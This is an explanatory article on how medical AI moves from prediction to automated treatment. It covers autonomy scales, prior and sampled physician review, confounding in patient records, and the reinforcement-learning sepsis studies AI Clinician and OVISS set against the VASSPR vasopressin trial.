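# From clinical prediction to automated treatment: when medical AI decides rather than advises, and the oversight this requires

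## The four kinds of clinical analytics and the point where software acts

Clinical analytics is the use of patient data, such as laboratory results, scans, device readings and medical records, to support decisions about care. According to StatPearls, a medical reference work, hospitals first used electronic records in the 1960s, mostly for billing, payroll and research, and later extended them to admissions and laboratory work. Software now uses such records to estimate a patient's risk of readmission, warn of a dangerous drug combination or propose a dose. A few systems also carry out what they propose. Some insulin pumps adjust their own delivery, and some eye-screening systems issue a result without a doctor looking at the photographs.

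Writers usually distinguish four kinds of clinical analytics. Descriptive analytics summarises what happened to a patient or a group of patients. Diagnostic analytics looks for the reason it happened. Predictive analytics uses past data to estimate what is likely to happen next, and prescriptive analytics recommends what to do about it. StatPearls adds discovery analytics, in which researchers search data for unknown patterns without a hypothesis, but this serves research more than individual patient care.

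O'Reilly's *Predictive Analytics for Healthcare* presents the four kinds of analytics as a ladder for a single patient, with each step giving more valuable insight than the one below but being harder to achieve reliably. *Exploring trends and autonomy levels of adaptive business intelligence in healthcare*, a systematic review, found that the health systems it covered emphasized prediction more than prescription, the step above it.

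### One patient on the ladder

One example is an adult with type 2 diabetes, a condition in which the body responds poorly to insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Many patients start on other medicines and need insulin once those medicines lose their effect, according to UVA Health. This patient injects 20 units of long-acting insulin every evening and wears a glucose sensor. The figures are illustrative.

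In the descriptive step, the software reports that the patient's morning glucose averaged 170 milligrams per decilitre over the past two weeks, against a target of 80 to 130. In the diagnostic step, it compares the sensor readings with the patient's log of injections and meals. Glucose stayed high and level all night, and the log shows no missed doses or late meals, which suggests that the insulin dose is too small. In the predictive step, a model estimates a 3% chance that glucose will fall low enough in the coming week to cause confusion or loss of consciousness. In the prescriptive step, the software recommends raising the evening dose from 20 units to 22.

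Each step depends on the ones before it. Suppose the log was wrong and the patient had skipped several injections. The average would still be accurate, but the explanation and the advice would be wrong. If the patient then started taking every injection at the higher dose, they could end up with too much insulin.

Clinicians call this adjustment of doses titration. It is time-consuming for them and their patients, and UVA Health notes that it has no standard method. Anas El Fathi, a researcher there, developed an algorithm that analyses two weeks of sensor data and generates a weekly dose recommendation.

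After all four steps, the patient is still injecting 20 units. A further step is needed to put the new dose into effect. A doctor might change the prescription, an app might tell the patient to inject 22 units tonight, or a pump might automatically deliver more insulin. The ladder has no separate place for this step, and accounts of prescriptive analytics tend to treat it as part of the recommendation, although a recommended treatment and an automated one are quite different for the patient. StatPearls, for instance, defines prescriptive analytics as recommending actions, but its clinical examples include systems that "help automate treatment and practice guidelines".

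### What the output says, and what authority it has

The ladder therefore conflates the content of an output with its authority. The content may be a summary, an explanation, a forecast or a recommendation. The authority is what the output can bring about without anyone's agreement.

A system's place on the ladder does not determine whether it advises or decides. A suggested drug dose is at the top of the ladder, but it is only advice if a doctor must decide whether to prescribe it. This is clinical decision support, in which software gives a clinician information or recommendations and the clinician makes the decision. An eye-screening system that issues its own result is lower on the ladder, since its output is a diagnosis and not a treatment, but it decides because its result stands without a doctor's reading. (A medical diagnosis names the disease, which is slightly different from the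 search for causes in diagnostic analytics.) Even a forecast can trigger action if, for example, a hospital connects a risk score to its paging system, so that a high score summons the emergency team before anyone has looked at the score.

A system's place on the ladder is therefore a poor guide to the supervision it needs. A more useful marker is the point of execution, past which a system's output takes effect on a patient's care unless a person intervenes. A system is autonomous if it operates past this point for a stated task, within stated limits.

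Suppose the recommendation to add two units of insulin reaches the doctor as a pop-up alert. If the doctor ignores it, the dose stays at 20 units, so the software is advising. But whether software advises or decides depends on the action in question. Some alerts block a prescription until the doctor responds. If the doctor does nothing, the prescription stays blocked, so the software has decided to block it, although it has not changed a dose.

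The same is true of a pre-filled order. The software has entered 22 units, but the order isn't sent until the doctor signs it. The doctor can now agree with one click, but has to edit the order to disagree.

A doctor might open a list of 60 dose changes at the end of the day and approve them all together. Strictly, the software has still not passed the point of execution, because the orders wait for that approval. But the test only identifies what happens by default, not whether the doctor examined each order, and people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking (automation bias). With a small change in the settings, the hospital could send out every order that nobody had rejected by six o'clock. The software would then be past the point of execution, even if the same doctor looked at the same list.

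The hardest case is an instruction that the patient follows alone. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan, a health insurer, describes a system called d-Nav that recommends insulin doses to people with type 2 diabetes, one dose at a time, with minimal involvement from a clinician. For clinical review, it is sensible to treat such a system as past the point of execution, because if the clinician does nothing, the patient takes the new dose. Read literally, the test would place the system short of that point, since no insulin enters the body until the patient injects it. The patient can still refuse in practice, but most patients cannot judge whether 22 units is right, and their role is mainly to carry out the instruction.

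An insulin pump that adjusts its own delivery is a closed-loop system. It measures glucose, computes a dose, delivers the insulin and measures again. It acts while the patient is asleep and continues until someone stops it.

### Three scales of autonomy

Researchers and professional bodies have drawn up more detailed scales of autonomy. The most influential comes from engineering psychology and is not specific to medicine. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) sought an objective basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far. They argued that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Their model has four stages, each of which a designer can automate to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action.

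For the degree of automation, they used a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan helped devise in the 1970s. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. The clinical cases fall in the middle of the scale. At level 4 the computer suggests one option. At level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, at level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto before acting, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the person. The point of execution falls between levels 5 and 6, because at level 6 a batch of orders no longer waits for a signature and goes out at six o'clock unless someone vetoes it.

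Danielle Bitterman and colleagues proposed a scale for medical AI in 2020. Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, list its five levels as data presentation, decision support, conditional automation, high automation and full automation. The last three names match those in the standard scale for self-driving cars, where a system with conditional automation does the task but a person must take over on request, one with high automation needs no such help within set conditions, and one with full automation needs none under any conditions. On the medical scale, software moves from advising to acting after decision support. The National Academy of Medicine's *Meeting the Moment* cites the same work for a simpler division between assistive tools, which involve a human to some degree in the analysis and decision, and autonomous tools, which operate independently. *Defining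 autonomy in medical AI*, a short statement from a Harvard Medical School programme, calls the level of autonomy developers intend for a system a critical part of assessing its risk.

The American Medical Association's scale, *CPT Appendix S*, has a more practical purpose. It classifies AI services for Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the code set that the association maintains and American clinicians use to report their services for payment. The panel in charge of the codes revised the wording in May 2026. The association's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* reports that there was one AI-classified code in 2021 and that the panel has since accepted 43, including codes for insulin dosing.

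In the current wording, software is assistive when it provides clinically relevant data without deriving a new measure or drawing a conclusion. It is augmentative when it derives a clinically meaningful measure, such as a risk score, that goes beyond "adding, averaging, measuring, or otherwise reporting descriptive statistics". It is autonomous when it generates clinically meaningful interpretations without a clinician's involvement at the time. The autonomous category then has three levels:

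- Level I: the software recommends a definitive diagnosis or a specific treatment, and a clinician must judge whether to implement or reject it.
- Level II: the clinician has a reasonable opportunity to stop an impending action before it happens, for example through an alert.
- Level III: the software starts the action automatically, and the action continues unless a clinician chooses to intervene.

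Under these definitions, a system can be autonomous even if it only recommends treatment. For the patient with diabetes, the average morning glucose is too simple to be augmentative, but the estimated risk of a dangerous low is augmentative because it is a risk score. The advice to add two units is autonomous at Level I because it recommends a specific treatment, even though the dose cannot change until a doctor agrees. AAPC's *CPT® 0741T, Under Remote Insulin Dose Calculation and Monitoring System* summarises an existing code in the set as covering a "remote autonomous algorithm–based recommendation system" for insulin doses.

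The 2026 revision of the American Medical Association's *Appendix S* made the boundary inside the autonomous category clearer. In the 2025 version, Level II software initiated diagnosis or treatment options that a clinician could override, but those options "may require" a clinician's action to implement, so it was unclear what would happen if the clinician did nothing. The 2026 text refers to an impending action that the clinician can negate, which implies that the action otherwise goes ahead. The point where software acts now falls between Levels I and II.

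The table below applies the three scales to the cases discussed so far.

| Case | Does it happen if no person acts? | Parasuraman and colleagues | Bitterman and colleagues | American Medical Association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-up alert advising two more units | No | Level 4 | Decision support | Autonomous, Level I |
| Pre-filled order | No | Level 5 | Decision support | Autonomous, Level I |
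| Batch that waits for approval | No | Level 5 | Decision support | Autonomous, Level I |
| Batch that goes out unless rejected | Yes | Level 6 | Conditional automation or above | Autonomous, Level II |
| Dose instruction the patient follows alone | Yes for the clinician, no for the patient | Level 4 if the patient is the human in control | No clear place | No clear place |
| Pump that adjusts its own delivery | Yes | Level 7 or above | Conditional or high automation | Autonomous, Level III |
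| Eye screening that issues its own result | Yes for the result, no for any treatment | High for analysis and decision, low for action | Conditional or high automation | Autonomous, level unclear |

The scales agree on most of the cases. The patient who acts alone is the hardest to classify, because the scales are designed for one human in charge of the machine, and in the two medical scales that human is a clinician. Eye screening is also hard to classify. The 2025 appendix listed retinal imaging as its example of an autonomous service, one that needs no clinician's interpretation, but the current levels are mostly about starting treatment, and a screening result starts none. The four-stage model fits screening better because it can show high automation in the decision and low automation in the action.

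Newer proposals take a similar approach. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, on robots in clinical care, argues that a single label hides important differences. It recommends reporting separately what the robot can do, what the AI can recommend, how far the work proceeds without human input, and who approves, overrides and remains accountable. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* keeps a single scale, on which the software needs explicit human approval up to Level 2 and acts on the clinical environment only from Level 3.

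### Review before and after the action

Clinicians can still check a system's work once it is past the point of execution, but they are then judging a series of actions, most of which have already happened. The American Medical Association expects physicians to oversee Level III software, typically over several interventions, to see whether treatment is meeting its goals.

Clinicians can review outputs in three ways. In prior review, a clinician approves each output before it takes effect. In retrospective review, a clinician checks each output afterwards. In sampled review, a clinician checks only a fraction of outputs, also afterwards.

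A trial in Utah is designed to use all three in turn. Doctronic, a company that offers an AI health assistant, has an agreement with the state that allows its software to renew existing prescriptions. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), physicians review every renewal decision for the first 250 patients before the prescription goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision afterwards. After that, they review 5 to 10% of renewals each month. Throughout, the software must hand over cases that are complex, unsafe or outside the guidelines to a physician (known as escalation).

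The software crosses the point of execution when the 251st patient arrives. Its output is still a decision to renew a particular drug, and only the authority of that decision changes. Utah's agreement with a second company, Legion, covers psychiatric medicines and sets a minimum rate of physician agreement for each of the first two stages. Physicians must agree with the software in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. That allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second.

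Prior review can stop a wrong renewal before it reaches anyone, while retrospective review can only limit the damage. How much it limits depends largely on how soon the review happens. A physician who notices the error that afternoon may still reach the pharmacy in time, but after a week the patient may have taken seven doses. Sampled review will miss most individual errors. If the software handles 1,000 renewals in a month and gets two wrong, a random sample of 5% has about a 10% chance of including at least one of the errors, and a sample of 10% has about a 19% chance. Sampling can reveal that a system's general performance is getting worse, but it offers little protection to the patient with the wrong prescription.

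In April 2026 the Doctronic trial had not yet reached the later stages. The software was still giving advice, because a licensed physician was reviewing every refill, as the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) pointed out in reply to a letter calling for the trial's immediate suspension.

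## How software gets from a predicted risk to a recommended treatment

In the diabetes example, the software estimated a 3% chance of dangerously low blood sugar and then recommended two more units of insulin. The estimate alone cannot justify the recommendation, because it describes the coming week on the current dose of 20 units, and choosing a dose requires comparing how the patient would fare on 20 units and on 22. *Clinical Application of Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Critical Care Medicine*, a 2022 editorial, similarly notes that models that predict death identify patients at risk but not how to reduce the risk. A doctor who reads a risk score can judge what treatment would help, but software that carries out treatment itself has to get that judgement from another source, often the records of patients whom doctors have already treated.

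### Risk and benefit

A risk model estimates P(Y = 1 | X = x), the probability that a patient with characteristics x will have an outcome Y, such as death. A treatment decision needs two probabilities for the same patient. If Y₁ stands for the outcome with the treatment and Y₀ for the outcome without it, the expected benefit is

P(Y₀ = 1 | X = x) − P(Y₁ = 1 | X = x),

or the risk of death without treatment minus the risk with it. Statisticians call this difference a treatment effect.

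Suppose two patients could receive the same drug.

| | Risk of death without the drug | Risk of death with the drug | Benefit | Patients treated per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 40% | 38% | 2 points | 50 |
| Patient B | 10% | 5% | 5 points | 20 |

A hospital that ranks patients by risk treats patient A first, while one that ranks them by benefit treats patient B first. If there are 1,000 patients like each of them but only enough of the drug for 1,000 people, treating those like patient A prevents about 20 deaths, while treating those like patient B prevents about 50. If the drug also caused fatal bleeds, not counted in the table, in 3% of the people who took it, it would raise patient A's overall risk of death but still lower patient B's.

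Ranking patients by risk often works well enough. If a drug cuts everyone's risk by a quarter, patient A's risk falls from 40% to 30%, and patient B's falls from 10% to 7.5%. Patient A therefore comes first whether patients are ranked by risk or by benefit. Doctors rely on something like this reasoning when they give cholesterol-lowering drugs to people with a high predicted risk of a heart attack. The approach fails when patients are at high risk for reasons the treatment cannot change.

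Researchers can check a risk model by comparing its predictions with what happens. If the model is accurate, about ten of every 100 patients given a 10% risk of death will die. Researchers cannot check a drug's estimated benefit for a patient this way, because the patient either gets the drug or goes without it, and nobody sees the other outcome. A randomised trial can estimate the average benefit by comparing death rates between patients who got the drug and patients who didn't, because random assignment makes the two groups alike on average. Hospital records cover far more patients than trials do, but doctors chose who got the drug, so the treated and untreated patients may have differed in ways that affected their survival.

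### Patients whose risk is low because of their treatment

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that tested several kinds of machine learning on patients with pneumonia. The project aimed to predict each patient's probability of death so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate method, and on one dataset they achieved an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical technique. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the maximum is 1.

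Another method in the project was less accurate but produced rules that people could read. According to one rule, patients with asthma were less likely than others to die of pneumonia. The pattern was real, but it arose because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where effective treatment lowered their risk of dying below that of other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide on admissions would have sent these patients home without the treatment that had lowered their risk.

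The researchers reasoned that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern, and possibly others that nobody could see. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but they could correct this by changing one number. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on 14,199 patients from the project and found the asthma pattern again. Their model also rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective. They suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care.

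The low predicted risk for asthma patients was correct under existing care, but it was the wrong answer to the hospital's question of what would happen to these patients at home. This is a form of confounding by indication, in which a doctor's reason for giving a treatment also affects the outcome, so the records mix the effect of that reason with the effect of the treatment. More often, this makes a useful treatment look harmful. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the example of sicker patients, who receive more aggressive treatment and also die more often. An analyst who ignores how ill they were may conclude that the treatment is killing them.

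To estimate a treatment's effect from medical records, researchers usually compare treated and untreated patients who were equally ill. This works only if the records contain everything that influenced both the doctor's decision and the outcome. If a doctor started a drug because the patient looked sicker than you would expect from the recorded measurements, the analyst may have no way to know. Gottesman and colleagues point out that no statistical test can establish that the records are complete. Researchers therefore have to rely on clinicians' knowledge of the disease to judge whether anything important is missing.

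### Predictions that make themselves come true

A model can also do harm by leading clinicians to treat patients differently from those in its training data. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example. A medical centre gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because of side effects, it decides to reserve the treatment for those with the longest expected survival. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so under the new policy they no longer get radiotherapy. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the centre is now withholding treatment from the patients who would gain most from it.

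The figures below are illustrative and assume 100 patients of each kind.

| | Before: everyone gets radiotherapy | After: only slow-growing tumours get it |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survivors, slow-growing tumours | 70 | 70 |
| Six-month survivors, fast-growing tumours | 50 | 30 |
| All survivors | 120 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, but the AUC rises because the model had ranked patients with fast-growing tumours below the others, and withholding treatment widened the gap between the two groups. Anyone who audited only the AUC would count the deployment as a success.

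A model's AUC can also fall because the model helps patients. Suppose a model identifies people at high risk of a heart attack, and doctors start giving them an effective drug that nobody received before. The drug prevents some of the predicted heart attacks, so the AUC falls. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore argue that a change in AUC has no fixed meaning. To interpret it, a hospital also needs to know whether the predicted outcome is good or bad, and whether it treated everyone or no one before it adopted the model.

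Calibration, the other common measure of accuracy, does not solve the problem. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about half of the patients to whom it gives a 50% chance of survival do survive. In the radiotherapy case, the model gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 50% chance and only 30% survived, so checking calibration would reveal a change. But calibration would also be off if deployment had helped patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for decisions, because outcomes have not changed.

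Their proofs cover a deliberately simple case with one yes-or-no characteristic, which doctors had ignored while giving the treatment to either everyone or no one. Real care is less uniform, but their simulations produced harmful models whose AUC rose, without assuming extreme treatment effects. Doctors also do use predictions in this way. For example, the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile. To find out whether such a score helps, researchers have to compare patients' outcomes with and without it.

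### Learning a treatment policy from records

So far this section has covered a single decision about whether to treat a patient. In intensive care, doctors adjust treatment repeatedly as the patient responds, and early decisions can affect which later ones make sense. Software for this kind of problem needs a treatment policy, a rule that assigns a treatment to each patient state. Researchers often use reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which software finds the actions that bring the highest total reward over time. The software can learn by trial and error in games and robotics, but it cannot experiment freely on patients, so medical researchers usually train it on records of past care.

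Gottesman and colleagues explain the method using sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. They used the records of 19,275 intensive care patients and divided each stay into four-hour steps. The state summarizes the patient's condition at each step, drawing on 47 measurements and other details. The action is a combination of doses of fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Each treatment has five dose levels, so there are 25 possible actions. The reward is zero until the last step, when it is positive if the patient survived and negative if the patient died.

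The value of a policy is the average total reward per patient if doctors followed it. Researchers often multiply later rewards by a discount factor, γ, once for each step of delay. In the sepsis example, survival was worth +100, death was worth −100, and γ was 0.95. The average stay lasted 13 steps and 21% of patients died, so the value of the doctors' own policy was about 0.95¹³ × (79 − 21), or 30.

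A common way to learn a policy is to estimate Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and choosing the best actions from then on. The software starts with rough guesses and improves them by going through the recorded steps. If a patient in state s received action a, earned reward r and moved to state s′, the new target for the estimate is

r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) among all possible actions a′).

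After many passes through the data, the reward at the end of the stay affects the estimates for decisions made days earlier. The policy then selects the action with the highest estimate in each state.

"All possible actions" includes some that doctors almost never took in that state, so the estimate for those actions has little data behind it and may be far too high. In experiments by Gottesman and colleagues, learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had treated nearly all of these patients aggressively, and many had died anyway. With almost no record of what happened to such patients without aggressive treatment, the software rated minimal treatment above the option with known bad results.

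The set of treatments available to the software can also skew its decisions. When the researchers let it decide only when to put patients on a breathing tube, it chose the tube noticeably more often than doctors did. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, but the tube was the only treatment it could select. The excess disappeared once it could also select fluids and vasopressors.

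The way researchers summarise a patient greatly affects which treatments the software recommends. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients' measurements into 100 groups and treated each group as a state. They then repeated the sorting from different random starting points, with the same data and the same algorithm. The resulting policies agreed with the original on only about 26% of treatment choices. With 200 groups, agreement fell to about 14%. At least some of those policies must have recommended poor treatments, so a reliable way of evaluating them is important.

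### Evaluating a policy on past patients

The direct way to evaluate a policy is to use it on patients and see how they do. Before taking that risk, researchers want an estimate from existing records, but those records show the results of the doctors' decisions, not the policy's. The standard solution is importance sampling, which gives more weight to past patients whose treatment resembled what the policy would have recommended. Let π be the new policy, μ the doctors' behaviour, N the number of patients and Rₙ the total reward for patient n. The estimated value of the policy is

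V̂(π) = (1/N) × Σₙ wₙRₙ

and the weight of patient n is

wₙ = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / μ(aₜ | sₜ).

The symbol ∏ means the ratios for all of the patient's decisions are multiplied together. Each ratio is the policy's probability of choosing the treatment the patient received, divided by the doctors' probability of choosing it. Suppose doctors give a drug to half of the patients in a certain state, and the policy would give it to all of them. A patient who received the drug gets a ratio of 1 divided by 0.5, or 2. A patient who did not receive it gets a ratio of zero and is not counted. The patients who received the drug count double to make up for those who are not counted.

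Multiplying probabilities across decisions can leave very few patients whose treatment matched the policy throughout. If a policy makes ten yes-or-no decisions and doctors match each one half the time, independently of the others, the chance that a patient's treatment matched all ten is 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Among the 19,275 patients in the sepsis data, about 19 would have had treatment that matched throughout, and each would have a weight of 1,024. If one of the 19 had died instead of surviving, the policy's estimated death rate would rise by about five percentage points. Stays in the sepsis data can include up to 20 decisions, and with 20, treatment would match throughout for only about one patient in a million.

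If doctors match the policy's recommendation 90% of the time at each decision, about 35% of patients follow the policy through ten decisions. Researchers can therefore use records to evaluate a policy fairly precisely if it closely resembles current practice, but only very poorly if it differs greatly, as it would need to for the software to be worth having.

*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes importance sampling as unbiased, meaning correct on average, but unstable when the two policies have little in common. A common variant, weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N, which makes the estimate steadier but introduces some bias. Other methods fill gaps in the data using a model of how patients respond. Gottesman and colleagues compared several methods on the sepsis data. The unweighted estimates covered a range many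 orders of magnitude wider than the range of possible true values. An estimate based entirely on a model gave the learned policy a score of about 70, although a policy under which every patient survived would score only about 50 with an average length of stay. One weighted method rated the learned policy above the doctors, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers switched to another that did not use a model.

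More data would help with the instability but not with confounding. The formula assumes that the state includes every factor that influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcome. If the state leaves out an important one, a larger dataset makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

Some treatments are easier to evaluate because their results come quickly. In sepsis, the main outcome, survival, may be known only after days of decisions. In diabetes, as Gottesman and colleagues note, software could receive a reward at every step for keeping glucose in range. This is one reason insulin dosing has been a more promising candidate for automation.

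### The AI Clinician

The best-known policy of this kind is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues introduced in 2018 to recommend doses of fluids and vasopressors for patients with sepsis. *Artificial intelligence in health care*, an article on accountability and safety, describes it as a proof-of-concept system from Imperial College London. According to *OVISS*, a review on the critical care website The Bottom Line, its developers concluded that the treatments it selected were better on average than those of human clinicians.

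That conclusion came from the records of past patients, so the problems of overlap and confounding apply to it. Komorowski knew of these problems because he had co-written the paper by Gottesman and colleagues, which appeared several months before the AI Clinician. That paper's warnings about sepsis policies therefore came partly from the same researchers as the system. In *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, Yu and Huang (2023) wrote that methods for learning sepsis treatment still faced "a severe evaluation challenge", partly because sepsis is poorly understood.

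### The vasopressin study

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied a narrower question, when to add a second drug for septic shock. In this condition, the most dangerous form of sepsis, blood pressure stays low even after the patient has received fluids. Doctors usually start with the vasopressor norepinephrine and may add vasopressin, but guidelines do not settle when. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), published in *JAMA*, used reinforcement learning to look for the best time.

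The researchers trained the software on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals. They evaluated the rule it produced on another 628 patients from those hospitals and on 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States. Every hour, for up to 120 hours, the rule chose between starting vasopressin and waiting. The Bottom Line reports that the software lost 20 points if a patient died and gained one for each hour of survival. The software also gained points for improvements in blood pressure, organ function and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, and when the patient needed less norepinephrine.

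The rule recommended vasopressin for far more patients than doctors gave it to, and recommended starting it when patients were less ill. The table shows the results for the 10,217 patients outside the original hospitals. All values below the first row are medians.

| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Hours since the onset of shock | 5 | 4 |
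| Norepinephrine dose (micrograms per kilogram per minute) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Organ failure score (0 to 24, higher is worse) | 9 | 7 |
| Lactate (millimoles per litre) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The rule scored an estimated 31 reward points more than the doctors under weighted importance sampling (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). In a regression that adjusted for recorded differences between patients, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when doctors' decisions matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). The odds of needing a machine to do the work of the kidneys were about half as high, while the odds of needing a ventilator did not differ.

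The samples are large and the external hospitals make the result more credible, but doctors' timing usually differed from the rule's. Among 2,362 patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and doctors also started it, only 338 (14%) received it in the hour the rule chose. The mortality comparison counted matches hour by hour, so it did not require doctors to have followed the rule throughout a patient's stay. This kept far more patients in the analysis, but made the comparison a less direct test of what would happen if a hospital adopted the rule.

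The result also depended on the researchers' modelling choices. It was no longer statistically significant when they used two-hour steps, weighted the parts of the reward equally, or lowered γ from 0.99 to 0.95. In the 628 patients held back from the original hospitals, the rule's advantage in reward was too uncertain to rule out a disadvantage.

The Bottom Line points out that the reward gives the same survival score to a patient who leaves intensive care after 24 hours as to one who dies there after 44, since 44 − 20 = 24. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, add that small rewards for better measurements can accumulate until they outweigh the penalty for death. They propose repeating the analysis with a penalty large enough to prevent this. They also criticise the simple rules that OVISS used for comparison, such as starting vasopressin only once norepinephrine exceeded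 0.7 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Guidelines mention that some doctors start vasopressin at 0.25 to 0.5, so a rule that starts at 0.25 would have been a fairer comparison.

Confounding is harder to assess. The data did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors brought it under control, and Murray and colleagues also list antibiotics among the missing factors. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated that an unrecorded factor could explain the whole association if it had a fairly modest link, of about 46%, with both mortality and treatment that matched the rule. They suggest that early vasopressin may be a sign of a more vigilant medical team, which could improve survival in many other ways. Murray and colleagues also urge caution because the apparent benefit was larger than they expected from earlier trials. A pooled analysis of trials of vasopressin and similar drugs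 put the relative risk of death at 0.95, with a confidence interval that included 1, or no effect.

Other intensive care records show how easily such associations arise. *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* (Rimawi, 2025) discusses data in which patients who started vasopressin at higher norepinephrine doses or lactate levels were more likely to die, and attributes this to how ill they were, not to the timing of the drug. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) examined 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol was to start vasopressin once the norepinephrine dose reached 0.25. Mortality was 31% when doctors followed the protocol and 53% when they did not. Following a fixed threshold was therefore also associated with better survival in this small sample, though de Nadal warns that the difference may not be causal. Among patients treated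 outside the protocol, those who received vasopressin too early had more heart rhythm problems and other complications than those who should have received it but did not, but this comparison involved only 57 patients.

### A randomised trial of earlier vasopressin

Kalimouttou and colleagues called for randomised trials before doctors used their rule at the bedside. A trial of vasopressin timing was already under way. Peltan, Groat and colleagues (2025) describe its design in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Trial*. Thirteen hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternated each month between adding vasopressin when the dose of norepinephrine or its equivalent reached 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute and waiting until it reached 0.4. Each hospital began with a randomly assigned strategy, and every adult with septic shock who received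 a vasopressor entered the trial.

The trial embedded its thresholds in the hospitals' ordering software. A doctor could sign one order in advance, and a nurse would then start vasopressin when the patient's dose reached the threshold. Doctors could still depart from the strategy. The main outcome was death within 28 days. The researchers expected about 2,050 patients, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 33.0% to 27.6%.

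*Septischer Schock* (Deutsches Ärzteblatt, November 2026) reported on a randomised trial in *JAMA* in which starting vasopressin earlier did not improve mortality or other outcomes. The trial appears to be VASSPR, since the report comes from Salt Lake City and concerns the same comparison.

The finding weakens the simplest reading of OVISS, that patients would do better if doctors gave vasopressin sooner. It does not refute the OVISS rule itself, because the trial used fixed thresholds and began more than a year before OVISS was published. Any benefit from the rule probably comes from choosing the right moment for each patient, and only a trial of the rule itself could show that. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care physician, made a similar distinction in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, saying that OVISS does not show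 reinforcement learning to be better than clinicians at these decisions. The OVISS researchers plan to use their model in real clinical settings, according to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*.

Newer policies still rest on similar evidence. VentPilot, which researchers in South Korea and the United States published in October 2026, recommends ventilator settings. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, *VentPilot's ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026), patients whose care more closely resembled the recommendations had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in a group of 283 patients, and 3.1 more in a separate group of 1,011. No patient in either group had received care guided by VentPilot.

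### Recommendations from a language model

A language model instead generates a recommendation by predicting what text should follow a prompt, using patterns learned from a vast body of writing and from human or automated feedback. Suppose a doctor asks one whether to start vasopressin in a patient whose norepinephrine dose has reached 0.2. The model may recommend waiting because guidelines mention doses of 0.25 and above. The OVISS rule may recommend starting because, among past patients in a similar state, its estimate of future reward was higher with vasopressin than without. The rule has a defined list of inputs, a fixed set of actions and an explicit reward that critics can examine. The language model usually has none of these for the decision at hand, and the explanation it generates may not reflect how it produced its answer.

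This does not make the language model's advice worse. It can draw on published randomised trials, which are better evidence of a treatment's effects than hospital records. It can also use a doctor's notes, which may mention the antibiotics and the source of infection missing from the OVISS data. But its information may be out of date. A model whose training ended before November 2026, and which cannot search for newer work, would have the favourable OVISS result but not the trial that found no benefit from earlier vasopressin.

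Researchers can evaluate a language model on past patients too. They would need to keep the model version, prompt wording and list of permitted answers the same, and run each case several times to estimate how often the model chooses each treatment. Those frequencies could replace π in the importance-sampling formula. The calculation would still suffer from poor overlap and confounding, and the researchers would have to remove any notes that reveal what the doctor decided next. The researchers would have to repeat the work if the supplier changed the model.

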